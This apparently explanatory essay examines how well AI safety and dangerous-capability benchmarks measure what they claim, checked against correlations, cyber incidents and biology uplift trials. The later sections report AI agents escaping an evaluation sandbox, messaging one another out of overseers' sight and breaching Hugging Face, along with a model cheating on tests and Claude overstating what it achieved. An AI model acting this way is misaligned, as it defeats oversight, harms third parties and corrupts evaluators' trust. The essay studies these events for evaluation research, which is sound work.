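Nobody designed existing AI benchmarks to fill such a grid. The closest attempt so far is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which Meera Desai and colleagues published in September 2026. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They gave each benchmark one of eleven labels, such as "reasoning" or "refusal", based on what its makers said it measured.

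Desai and colleagues then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model barely outscored the median one. On the other four, the scores seemed to reflect whether models followed the answer format. In one of these, bAbI, the instructions required a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 models got all 52 wrong. That left 48 benchmarks, and they calculated the rank correlation for every pair.

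Pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label, whether refusal, safety detection or bias, often had correlations near or below zero. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. A model's score on one bias benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because benchmarks with different capability labels agreed as closely as those with the same label when summarisation was excluded. A model's rank on a reasoning benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a knowledge benchmark about as well as its rank on another reasoning benchmark, as one would expect if general capability accounted for most of the scores.

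Scores on some safety benchmarks were also related to capability. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety labels, with an average difference of 0.04 in absolute correlation. The unsafe-behaviour group includes WMDP's knowledge questions and two sets of questions about how a model would behave. WMDP scores in this study depend on willingness to answer as well as knowledge, because refusals counted as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions.

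### Format and concept

Several of the bias benchmarks score gender and race separately, which allows a direct test of the effect of format. If they measured gender bias in particular, gender scores from different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher within a benchmark than between benchmarks with the same target.

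Desai and colleagues also used a regression to predict how closely each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would correlate. The predictors were whether the pair shared a label and whether it shared a format: multiple choice, free answers matched against a key by a program, or free answers marked by a judge model. Format had a coefficient of 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for the label. When they distinguished only between judge-marked and other benchmarks, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the label no longer helped predict the correlation.

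These figures probably overstate the effect of format. All but one of the refusal benchmarks used a judge model, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks did, so format hardly varied independently of subject. In the two-way version, reasoning and comprehension benchmarks also count as having different labels but the same format. If they agree because stronger models do well on both, the regression attributes that agreement to format.

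The only refusal benchmark without a judge is more informative. This is the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, a safety benchmark that also has a free-response part. Its model rankings were more similar to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of the free-response refusal tests. A format effect would produce this pattern, but the evidence comes from only one benchmark.

Teams could get much better evidence by writing the same problems in two formats. This would be especially useful for SecureBio's three biology tests. They are similar in style, so a high correlation between any two would be weak evidence of a shared biological skill until somebody had tried the questions in another format.

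### Testing for one trait or two

Two benchmarks can rank models alike even though individual models do well on different kinds of questions. Desai and colleagues therefore also looked at answers to single questions, using the simplest form of item response theory:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's level on the underlying trait and b is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. If θ is one unit higher, the chance is 73 per cent.

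For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers took an equal number of questions from each and hid a fifth of the models' answers. They predicted the hidden answers twice, once with a single trait per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate trait for each benchmark. If a model is good at law but bad at virology, a single trait puts it in the middle and predicts both badly, so separate traits should do better. If both benchmarks measure the same thing, separate traits should add almost nothing.

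They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows how much AUC improved with separate traits.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average improvement in AUC |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One reasoning and one knowledge | 0.011 |
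| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separate traits were needed slightly more for pairs of reasoning benchmarks than for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, which supports the finding that the reasoning and knowledge labels are hard to tell apart. They were also needed more for safety benchmarks with the same label (0.032 on average) than for capability benchmarks with the same label (0.012).

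The differences are small. The researchers resampled questions but not models, so the reported uncertainty intervals are too narrow to show whether the differences would hold for other models. The formula also assumes that every question separates strong from weak models equally well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models and rejected it for all eight. Within each benchmark, some questions separated models about ten times as sharply as others. A shared-trait test that allowed for this variation might give different results.

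### Relabelling BBQ and keeping over-refusal

The relabelling test checks whether a benchmark fits another group better than its current one. It takes the benchmark's average correlation with the proposed group, ignoring sign, and subtracts its average correlation with its current group. A positive result favours the new label.

Desai and colleagues applied it to BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. A typical BBQ question mentions a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, a difference of 0.15 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23).

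An improvement in BBQ accuracy could come entirely from better reasoning. This matters because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark from the study's collection that appeared in the release reports for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gym question makes the reasoning explanation convincing. The 0.15 alone does not prove it, because the bias benchmarks agree so poorly with one another that almost any of them might seem to belong elsewhere.

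Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful, passed the same test. Desai and colleagues tried moving OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, into the reasoning, knowledge and comprehension groups. The results ranged from −0.62 to −0.52, so OR-Bench clearly belonged with the other over-refusal benchmarks. When the researchers split the models by release date, the results stayed negative in both halves, but the intervals then included zero.

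Over-refusal is distinct from general capability but may not be distinct from refusal. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so scores on the two kinds of benchmark were negatively correlated (−0.42 on average). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise found that OR-Bench's harder questions and the main refusal benchmarks lay at opposite ends of a single factor, which they call refusal strictness. A single trait in the shared-trait test cannot represent two benchmarks whose scores move in opposite directions. Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores for this reason but do not report reversing the over-refusal scores, so part of the 0.062 in the table may reflect only the direction of scoring.

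### How far these results apply to dangerous capabilities

The study's main results held for both older and newer models, and when the researchers replaced their default judge model. They are harder to apply to dangerous-capability evaluations. Desai and colleagues excluded any benchmark that needed more than one exchange, so the study includes nothing like a long cyberattack or a conversation with a novice. Also, 43 of the 53 models are ones that anyone can download, many of them small, and format could affect stronger models either more or less.

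The labels are also broad. Two benchmarks labelled "refusal" may cover different harms, so their scores may agree poorly even if each benchmark measures its own harms well. Desai and colleagues state that weak correlations do not show that the safety benchmarks are badly made.

Some constructs have parts that need not correlate. The researchers' example is the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn baby's condition. A baby's heart rate and skin colour sometimes disagree, but that is no reason to reject the score. The ability to help with an attack may be similar, since it could combine planning, troubleshooting and finding materials. A team that expects its construct to work like this should say so in its written predictions.

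### The earlier "safetywashing" finding

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure more than general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put them on the same scale. They then combined each model's scores into a single capability score using the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. It captured about 71 per cent of that variation. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with every safety benchmark scored so that higher meant safer.

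| Safety benchmark | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| BBQ questions with a definite answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ questions with too little information | −0.37 |
| Resisting three kinds of attack on refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding sycophancy (repeating the user's opinion) | −0.67 |
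| WMDP chemistry | −0.81 |
| WMDP cyber | −0.86 |
| WMDP biology | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher score on one of these benchmarks as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They also argue that nobody can reliably predict from a benchmark's description whether it has this problem. For example, the two halves of BBQ gave opposite results.

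Desai and colleagues tested newer models, and their findings support much of this. The average BBQ accuracy they used includes both halves of the benchmark, which may be why it looked like a reasoning score. They also found that test format, like general capability, has an unwanted influence on scores. A low correlation with capability is a poor sign of quality, since many safety benchmarks that do not correlate with capability do not correlate with one another either. Ren and colleagues had acknowledged that a low correlation does not validate a benchmark.

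Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that safety is not a single quality. Across eight safety benchmarks, one factor explained 47 per cent of the variation between models and fitted badly, while three factors explained 77 per cent. They named the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm", after the content of the benchmarks in each group.

However, the groups also match how the benchmarks were scored. All four benchmarks in the refusal group used a language model as judge, both in the contextual-harm group used simple text matching, and the two in the truthfulness group used neither. AdvBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, grouped with a health benchmark that shared its scoring method instead of with the other refusal tests. The factors may therefore partly reflect test format, and rescoring all eight benchmarks with one judge model would be a good way to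 check.

### How much one general factor explains

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to a more varied collection of benchmarks, all from 2023 or later. The first component captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark contributed to it positively and by broadly similar amounts. Models scored higher on the second, much smaller component if they were relatively strong at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, but the component was only borderline distinguishable from noise.

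Other estimates are higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. These percentages depend on which models and benchmarks the researchers include, so none of them applies to AI in general. According to *ADELE technical blog*, one earlier study found a single general factor and another found three, partly because the sets of tests were not varied enough.

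The range of models compared also affects correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Its summary gives a median of 0.79 within a category such as mathematics or coding and 0.68 between categories, but its notes on method reverse those two figures. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates tends to raise such correlations, as a wide range of model strength did in BenchBench's comparisons.

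Kearns argues that the general factor in such studies is often mostly a proxy for model size. He proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, and he reports that it removes the dominant factor and fits the data better. This approach would be hard to use on today's leading models because developers often keep their size secret. For example, Desai and colleagues list no size for any of the ten closed models in their panel.

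None of this shows why one factor explains so much. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability makes models better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both.

If the link between capabilities is deep, a company that improves its model's coding and mathematics also makes it better at virology, whether or not it wants to. If the link is contingent, the company could leave virology out of the model's training, and the danger might stop growing.

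### Confound or real danger

Ren and colleagues read the WMDP correlations as a warning that models become more dangerous as they become more capable. This is quite plausible, because a novice whose experiment has failed needs a model that can read carefully, keep track of details and work out what went wrong, and those are general abilities. If they are part of what makes a model dangerous, adjusting for them removes some of what the evaluation is supposed to measure.

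The opposite view is that the correlation provides almost no information about weapons. WMDP shares its format and technical subjects with parts of MMLU and several other benchmarks of general capability, so models that improve at such tests will score higher on all of them. A high correlation with general capability is not enough to make a test a measure of danger, since a hard geography quiz would also have one.

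Both views can be partly right. Suppose that the test and novices' progress with a model's help each correlate at 0.8 with the model's general capability and have nothing else in common. They will then correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, but their partial correlation after controlling for general capability will be zero. A company with only this test would still learn something useful about danger. But it would learn more from the general capability score, and it could not use the test to show that removing virology from the training data had made the model safer.

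The general score is least useful for models that are much stronger or weaker in one field than they are overall. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score on its general index even if it is very capable in its own field. A company may also have removed hazardous knowledge from an otherwise strong model. A dangerous-capability evaluation that only tracks general capability would underrate the first model and overrate the second.

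More capable models are not necessarily more willing to cause harm, even if they can do more of it. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose unsafe actions, found only a weak correlation between that tendency and general capability.

The clearest evidence would come from comparing two versions of one model, one of them with its virology knowledge removed and its general scores intact. Researchers would give both versions the troubleshooting test and have novices use each one on a harmless laboratory procedure that needs the same skills. If the version without the knowledge scored lower and helped novices less, the test would be measuring a specific ability that matters. If it scored lower but helped novices just as much, the test would be measuring knowledge they did not need, and most of the help would be coming from the model's general ability. If it scored just as well,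 the test would probably be measuring general reasoning or skill with the test's format. Removal methods are imperfect, so the researchers would first have to check that the knowledge was gone and not just harder to bring out.

An easier check compares each model with itself across languages. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where general-knowledge scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.47. After the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. Models were therefore not noticeably easier to attack in the languages where their general-knowledge scores were unusually low.

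A team could do the same with subjects in place of languages. It would test each model's troubleshooting in virology, chemistry and network security, and specialists would rate the usefulness of the model's advice on separate problems in each field. The team would then subtract the averages for each model and each field. If models still gave better advice in the fields where their test scores were unusually high, differences in general capability could not explain the link.

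## Checking an evaluation against recorded harms

Recorded harms are documented incidents or misuse in the world, so they let evaluators compare a test with something other than another test or people's opinions of its answers. Before writing an evaluation, they can study past attacks and choose tasks that resemble what attackers do, which improves content validity. After running it, they can check whether models with high scores went on to do in practice what the evaluation tested, which would be evidence of criterion validity.

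A team shouldn't use the same incident both to write a task and to check whether the evaluation predicts harm. If it bases a task on a break-in that used a certain model, it already knows that the model can do something of that kind, so the model's success on the task is no evidence that the evaluation predicts harm. To check that, the team needs incidents that happened after it finalized the tasks.

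### How Google DeepMind chose its cyber tasks

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used past misuse to choose tasks. They started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which is a count of attempted AI use, not of attacks. The records appear to come from Google's data on how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries used its Gemini models, and examples include researching published security flaws and inventing company profiles. The records are therefore better evidence of what attackers wanted from AI than of what it enabled them to do.

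The team combined these attempts with Google's files on ordinary cyberattacks and a public database of major incidents. It kept the seven kinds of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI: fraudulent messages, malicious software, overloading a service, intercepting communications, two ways of attacking websites, and attacks through flaws that nobody has yet reported. The team relied partly on earlier capability evaluations to judge how much AI was likely to help, so this selection could also leave out a skill that those evaluations had missed.

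Next, the team looked for the costly steps in each attack. A standard model in computer security divides an attack into seven phases, from researching the target to stealing data or doing damage. Ten security experts at Google estimated the cost of each phase for 13 major attacks between 2010 and 2023, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak. They assumed that a Google security expert of medium skill would repeat the attack without AI. Each expert assessed two attacks, so seven attacks received two estimates and six received one. The team called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10 per cent of an attack's total cost.

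| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the malicious software or files | 9 | 35.9% |
| Researching the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Carrying out the final aim | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivering the malicious material | 4 | 8.3% |
| Controlling the compromised machines | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installing lasting access | 2 | 3.2% |

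Rodriguez and colleagues describe the highest of these shares as averages over the attacks in which the phase was a bottleneck. That can't be true of the whole column, because four of the shares are below the 10 per cent cut-off for a bottleneck. The shares add up to about 100 per cent, so they are probably averages over all 13 attacks.

The dollar figures are less stable than the shares. Leaving out one attack, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, cuts the average cost of the final phase from $525,000 to $16,500. The costs also depend on the threat model, since a professional may spend most of their time preparing software, while a novice might never get past researching the target.

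The team picked 50 existing challenges to match the skills that the bottlenecks require, rather than turning these incidents directly into tasks. The challenges came from a private library at Pattern Labs, the company where Gekker and colleagues work. Each one hides a piece of text called a flag on a simulated system, and the model succeeds by finding it. Because the challenges are unpublished, a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. But the connection between the 12,000 attempts and a score depends on judgements about which attacks are typical, which phases are bottlenecks, which skills those phases need and which challenges test those skills. The tasks may therefore be unrealistic even though the selection started from real misuse data.

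The team tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40 per cent on avoiding detection, 30 per cent on developing malicious software, 11 per cent on researching targets and 6 per cent on exploiting weaknesses. An evaluation of exploitation alone would not have covered avoiding detection, where the model did best. However, the team suspects that the detection challenges were easier because they required fewer long sequences of exact commands, so part of the difference may come from the format.

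Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and attack more targets, and did not give them new abilities. This was in effect a prediction that could be checked against later incidents.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from research to attack and deciding which data to take.

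The campaign partly fits what Google DeepMind had concluded in March. The attackers relied mostly on freely available security tools and used Claude to work quickly on several targets at once. But Claude also found and exploited weaknesses, the skill on which Gemini 2.0 Flash had scored worst. Gemini's results in March were therefore a poor guide to what attackers could do with Claude, another company's model, in September.

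Anthropic said when it announced the case that its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. This warned of the general trend, but a growth rate doesn't show when a model will be able to carry out most of an intrusion, and Anthropic remarked on how quickly this had happened at scale. It also did not name the version of Claude that the attackers used, so outsiders cannot compare that model's test scores with what it did in the campaign.

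In this case, Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. Real attackers must spend time checking such claims themselves, an obstacle that many tests leave out. In a challenge with a hidden flag, for instance, the flag confirms whether the model has succeeded. A test with automatic confirmation can therefore make a model look more useful to an attacker than it is.

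### AISI's simulated network attacks

Most cyber challenges test one skill at a time, whereas an intrusion requires many steps in the right order. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network where an attack involves 32 steps and AISI estimates a person would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

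Mythos Preview did not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary computers in the simulation. The score therefore reflected a different skill from the one the simulation was meant to test.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, as had the earlier version of Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 3 against 6 more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally capable. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before,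 is better evidence that it had improved.

Even one success shows that a model can do something under the test's conditions. AISI limited its conclusion to those conditions, saying that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once somebody had gained access. The simulations had no active defenders and didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

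Attackers were already using Claude for most of the work in real intrusions seven months before AISI reported that a model had finished The Last Ones alone. A test that counts only attacks completed without help can give a late warning, because real attackers step in when the model gets stuck. The average number of steps completed is probably a better early sign of this kind of misuse.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

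OpenAI's agents escaped from their cyber evaluation two months after AISI's second report. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says that the agents reached the internet from 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They found previously unknown flaws, gained wider access step by step and took private data. OpenAI concludes that autonomous agents can work together to attack systems with strong defences.

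METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. The capability can be judged without settling which explanation is right.

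On 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presented safety tests of the company's new models. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could find weaknesses and build parts of an attack, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself.

The intrusion does not prove this wrong, because the model mainly responsible was a different one, an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. One of its agents got into one machine by repeating an attack that the agents had already worked out, but Hugging Face's systems blocked it from getting wider access. This fits the test results fairly well. The system card may have been right about what GPT-5.6 Sol could do alone, but it gave little reassurance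 about what the model could do alongside hundreds of other agents.

Outside testers had reported mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that the model had low success rates but had discovered new flaws in widely used software. On 26 June, METR (2026) judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, because the model's cheating had made METR's own measurement unreliable. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated, METR estimated that it could complete tasks 71 hours long, with a 95 per cent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

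That result was useless as a measure of capability, but it showed that the model looked for ways around the test. The same tendency, combined with enough skill, led to the intrusion.

### Warnings outside the scores

The clearest warnings came from what agents did while failing their tasks. According to OpenAI, agents had used a security flaw to reach the internet by 26 May, and one of its teams noticed unauthorised internet access around the same time. In late June, agents in an evaluation called ExploitGym took control of a service that many of OpenAI's research systems shared. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service had failed, OpenAI found the compromise and took the service offline. After blocking the flaw, it resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents got out again the next day through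 a different flaw.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

ExploitGym's scoring could not capture this evidence. The benchmark tests whether a model can exploit particular software flaws, and OpenAI's own runs had never produced a solution to 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks, some of which are probably impossible, accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An agent that cannot solve its task but takes over the computers running the test receives a failing score, although it has shown more offensive ability than many agents that pass. Evaluators should therefore record what models do outside the set task and review it alongside the scores.

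### How far the conditions matched

An incident after a low score doesn't necessarily mean the test was bad, because the test and the incident may have involved different conditions. The table compares the two incidents with AISI's simulations.

| | Espionage campaign | AISI's simulations | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Chose targets and approved the main steps | Told the model to attack | Set a different task |
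| Target | About 30 real organisations | Small simulated networks | Live systems of an AI company |
| Starting point | Outside the target's network | Inside the network | Outside the target's network |
| Defences | Those of real organisations | No active defenders | Those of a real company |
| AI involved | Claude, in several copies at once | One model per attempt | About 700 agents sharing results |

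AISI's simulations were easier than the real attacks in some respects and harder in others. The model started inside an undefended network, but it had no human operator to correct it and no other agents to learn from.

Agents that share results can succeed far more often than an agent working alone. Suppose an attack has five steps and an agent has a 1 per cent chance of managing each one. An agent working alone would complete the attack once in ten billion attempts. If 700 agents try every step and share each success, the chance that at least one of them manages a given step is 1 − 0.99^700, or about 99.9 per cent. The group would then complete all five steps about 99.6 per cent of the time. This calculation overstates the group's chances because it treats the agents as independent, whereas copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places. Even so, it shows why testing single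 agents can rule out very little about what a large group could do. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone.

OpenAI had also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it let agents reason for much longer than its products allow. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and tools of OpenAI's public products could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task more than a hundredfold. The intrusion is therefore good evidence of what these models can do, but a poor guide to how often the public version would attack such systems.

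Outsiders can compare an incident with a test score only if the incident report contains the necessary details. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards. Evaluators would also need to know how many attempts the models made and how much help people gave them.

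### What the record leaves out

Records contain only the harms that somebody detected. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, a week after it ended, and it confirmed the link partly because both companies had found the same stolen credentials. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have left less evidence. Each AI company also sees only some of the harms, since Google's collection covers Gemini and Anthropic says it can see only how people use Claude.

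Changes in detection make trends in recorded misuse hard to interpret. Anthropic's November 2025 report concerned one group, while a public catalogue of malicious software lists 37 group codes for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. Misuse may have grown, but Anthropic had also expanded its detection after the espionage campaign, and the later report may cover other kinds of misuse. A rise in incidents alongside test scores would therefore not be enough on its own to show that the test was valid.

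Even a well-documented incident rarely shows how much difference the AI made. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the espionage campaign, but that share does not measure uplift. Without Claude, a well-funded state group might have hired more people and broken into the same organisations, in which case Claude saved it money and time but did not make the intrusions possible. Or the group might have managed only one or two targets. Measuring the uplift would require knowing what the same attackers would have achieved with their other tools.

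A recorded incident is also stronger evidence than the absence of one. A confirmed intrusion proves that the model had the capability under the conditions of that case, but a lack of intrusions can have many causes. The model may be incapable, safeguards may be working, attackers may not have tried, or nobody may have noticed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics of the alarm over Mythos Preview compare it with GPT-5.5, which does about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. If no serious attack using GPT-5.5 came to light, that would be only weak evidence that both models were harmless.

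Past incidents are least useful for anticipating new kinds of harm, which also affects how evaluators decide what to test. Rodriguez and colleagues named new risks from autonomous systems in their introduction, but all seven of their attack patterns were already well established, and none involved hundreds of agents sharing discoveries. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face intrusion the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so in March 2025 evaluators had no recorded example on which to base such a task.

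### Why biology has fewer cases to compare

In cybersecurity, these methods work as well as they do because attacks are frequent and leave traces on computers. Security companies reconstruct attacks for their clients, and an AI company can often see both the request and the resulting action in its own logs. A biological attack would happen mostly outside any computer. The AI company might see a question about a failed experiment, but it would not see whether the user had a laboratory, followed the advice or got any further. An attempt that failed in the laboratory might leave no public record.

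Biology has too few recorded cases to provide anything comparable to Google's 12,000 attempts. Experts could still estimate the cost of each step in the known cases, as they did for the 13 cyberattacks. But one of those 13 attacks can change the average cost of a phase from $16,500 to $525,000, so estimates based on three or four cases would mostly depend on which cases were included. The cases would also predate capable AI models, so they could show where attackers used to fail but not which of those failures a model would now prevent.

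A short record also makes it hard to rule out a danger. Suppose that ten groups had tried to make a biological weapon with a model's help and all ten had failed. Each group's true chance of success could still be as high as 26 per cent, because ten groups with that chance would all fail about one time in twenty. Evaluators also do not know how many groups have tried. The small number of recorded biological attacks is therefore weak evidence that a high score on the VCT is a false alarm. To find out whether the score predicts real outcomes, evaluators have to run their own trials, in which volunteers attempt harmless procedures.

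## Checking scores against trials, laboratory results and expert forecasts

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people who resemble the user in the threat model, randomly split them into two groups, and give both groups the same tasks, time and internet access. Only one group can also use language models. If that group does better, the difference is an estimate of uplift.

If volunteers could choose their group, those who chose to use the models might also be more motivated or better at biology. Random assignment spreads such differences across both groups, so a large gap in results probably comes from the models. The group without models also shows what people can already do with a search engine, which a model's benchmark score does not measure.

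In a trial, people must also notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, judge the advice and carry it out. Benchmarks such as the VCT leave out these steps. A second benchmark would usually leave them out too, so agreement between the two could not show whether the steps matter.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend adding a third condition in which the model does the tasks alone. This shows whether people improve on the model's answers or fail to make full use of them. They measure uplift as a ratio:

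uplift ratio = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If people succeed only with the model, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that the model has made a new capability possible. In a small trial, however, one lucky success in the model group could make the ratio infinite.

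Small trials have been common. Of the nine public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, four did not report how many people took part, and one had only eight people per group.

### Two studies from February 2026

Two larger studies appeared in the same month and seemed to disagree. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems solvable at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks.

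| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 biology novices | 153 people with little laboratory experience |
| Assignment | 10 people alternated between conditions; 47 had one condition each | Random: 77 with models, 76 without |
| Main models | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, later Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5, o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and others, later GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 |
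| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest task | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Main outcome | Accuracy on eight sets of tasks | Completing three laboratory tasks |
| Without models | About 5% | 6.6% |
| With models | Over 17% | 5.2% |
| Effect (95% interval) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The two effects are on different scales. A risk ratio is one group's success rate divided by the other's. An odds ratio first divides each group's chance of success by its chance of failure, which makes the effect look larger. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but a rise from about 5 to over 17 per cent is closer to three and a half times, which is still a large improvement.

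The eight sets of tasks included the VCT, SecureBio's two later biology tests and LAB-Bench. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, answered the questions in six of the sets. They alternated between working with and without models, so the study could compare each person's results with and without them. This removes differences in ability between people, but the alternation was not random and the sample was very small. The other 47 participants could program and worked on the two sets of longer tasks.

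On the VCT, novices scored 5.1 per cent without models and 27.7 per cent with them, above the virologists' average of about 22 per cent. Models improved their scores on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology planning task, on which people scored 58.2 per cent without models and 53.4 per cent with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models lost much of their advantage on this task because both groups had received the main scientific paper and didn't have to find the information. The instructions also left out a required section by mistake, which makes this result less reliable than the others.

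The models usually scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the models scored 49.2 per cent alone, while novices using them scored 25.3 per cent. A model's own score can therefore greatly exceed the score of a novice using it, even when the task requires no laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues' trial used harmless materials to model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were given five tasks. The first tested basic measuring skills. The next three formed the core sequence, in which participants tried to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. The fifth was to measure an amount of RNA.

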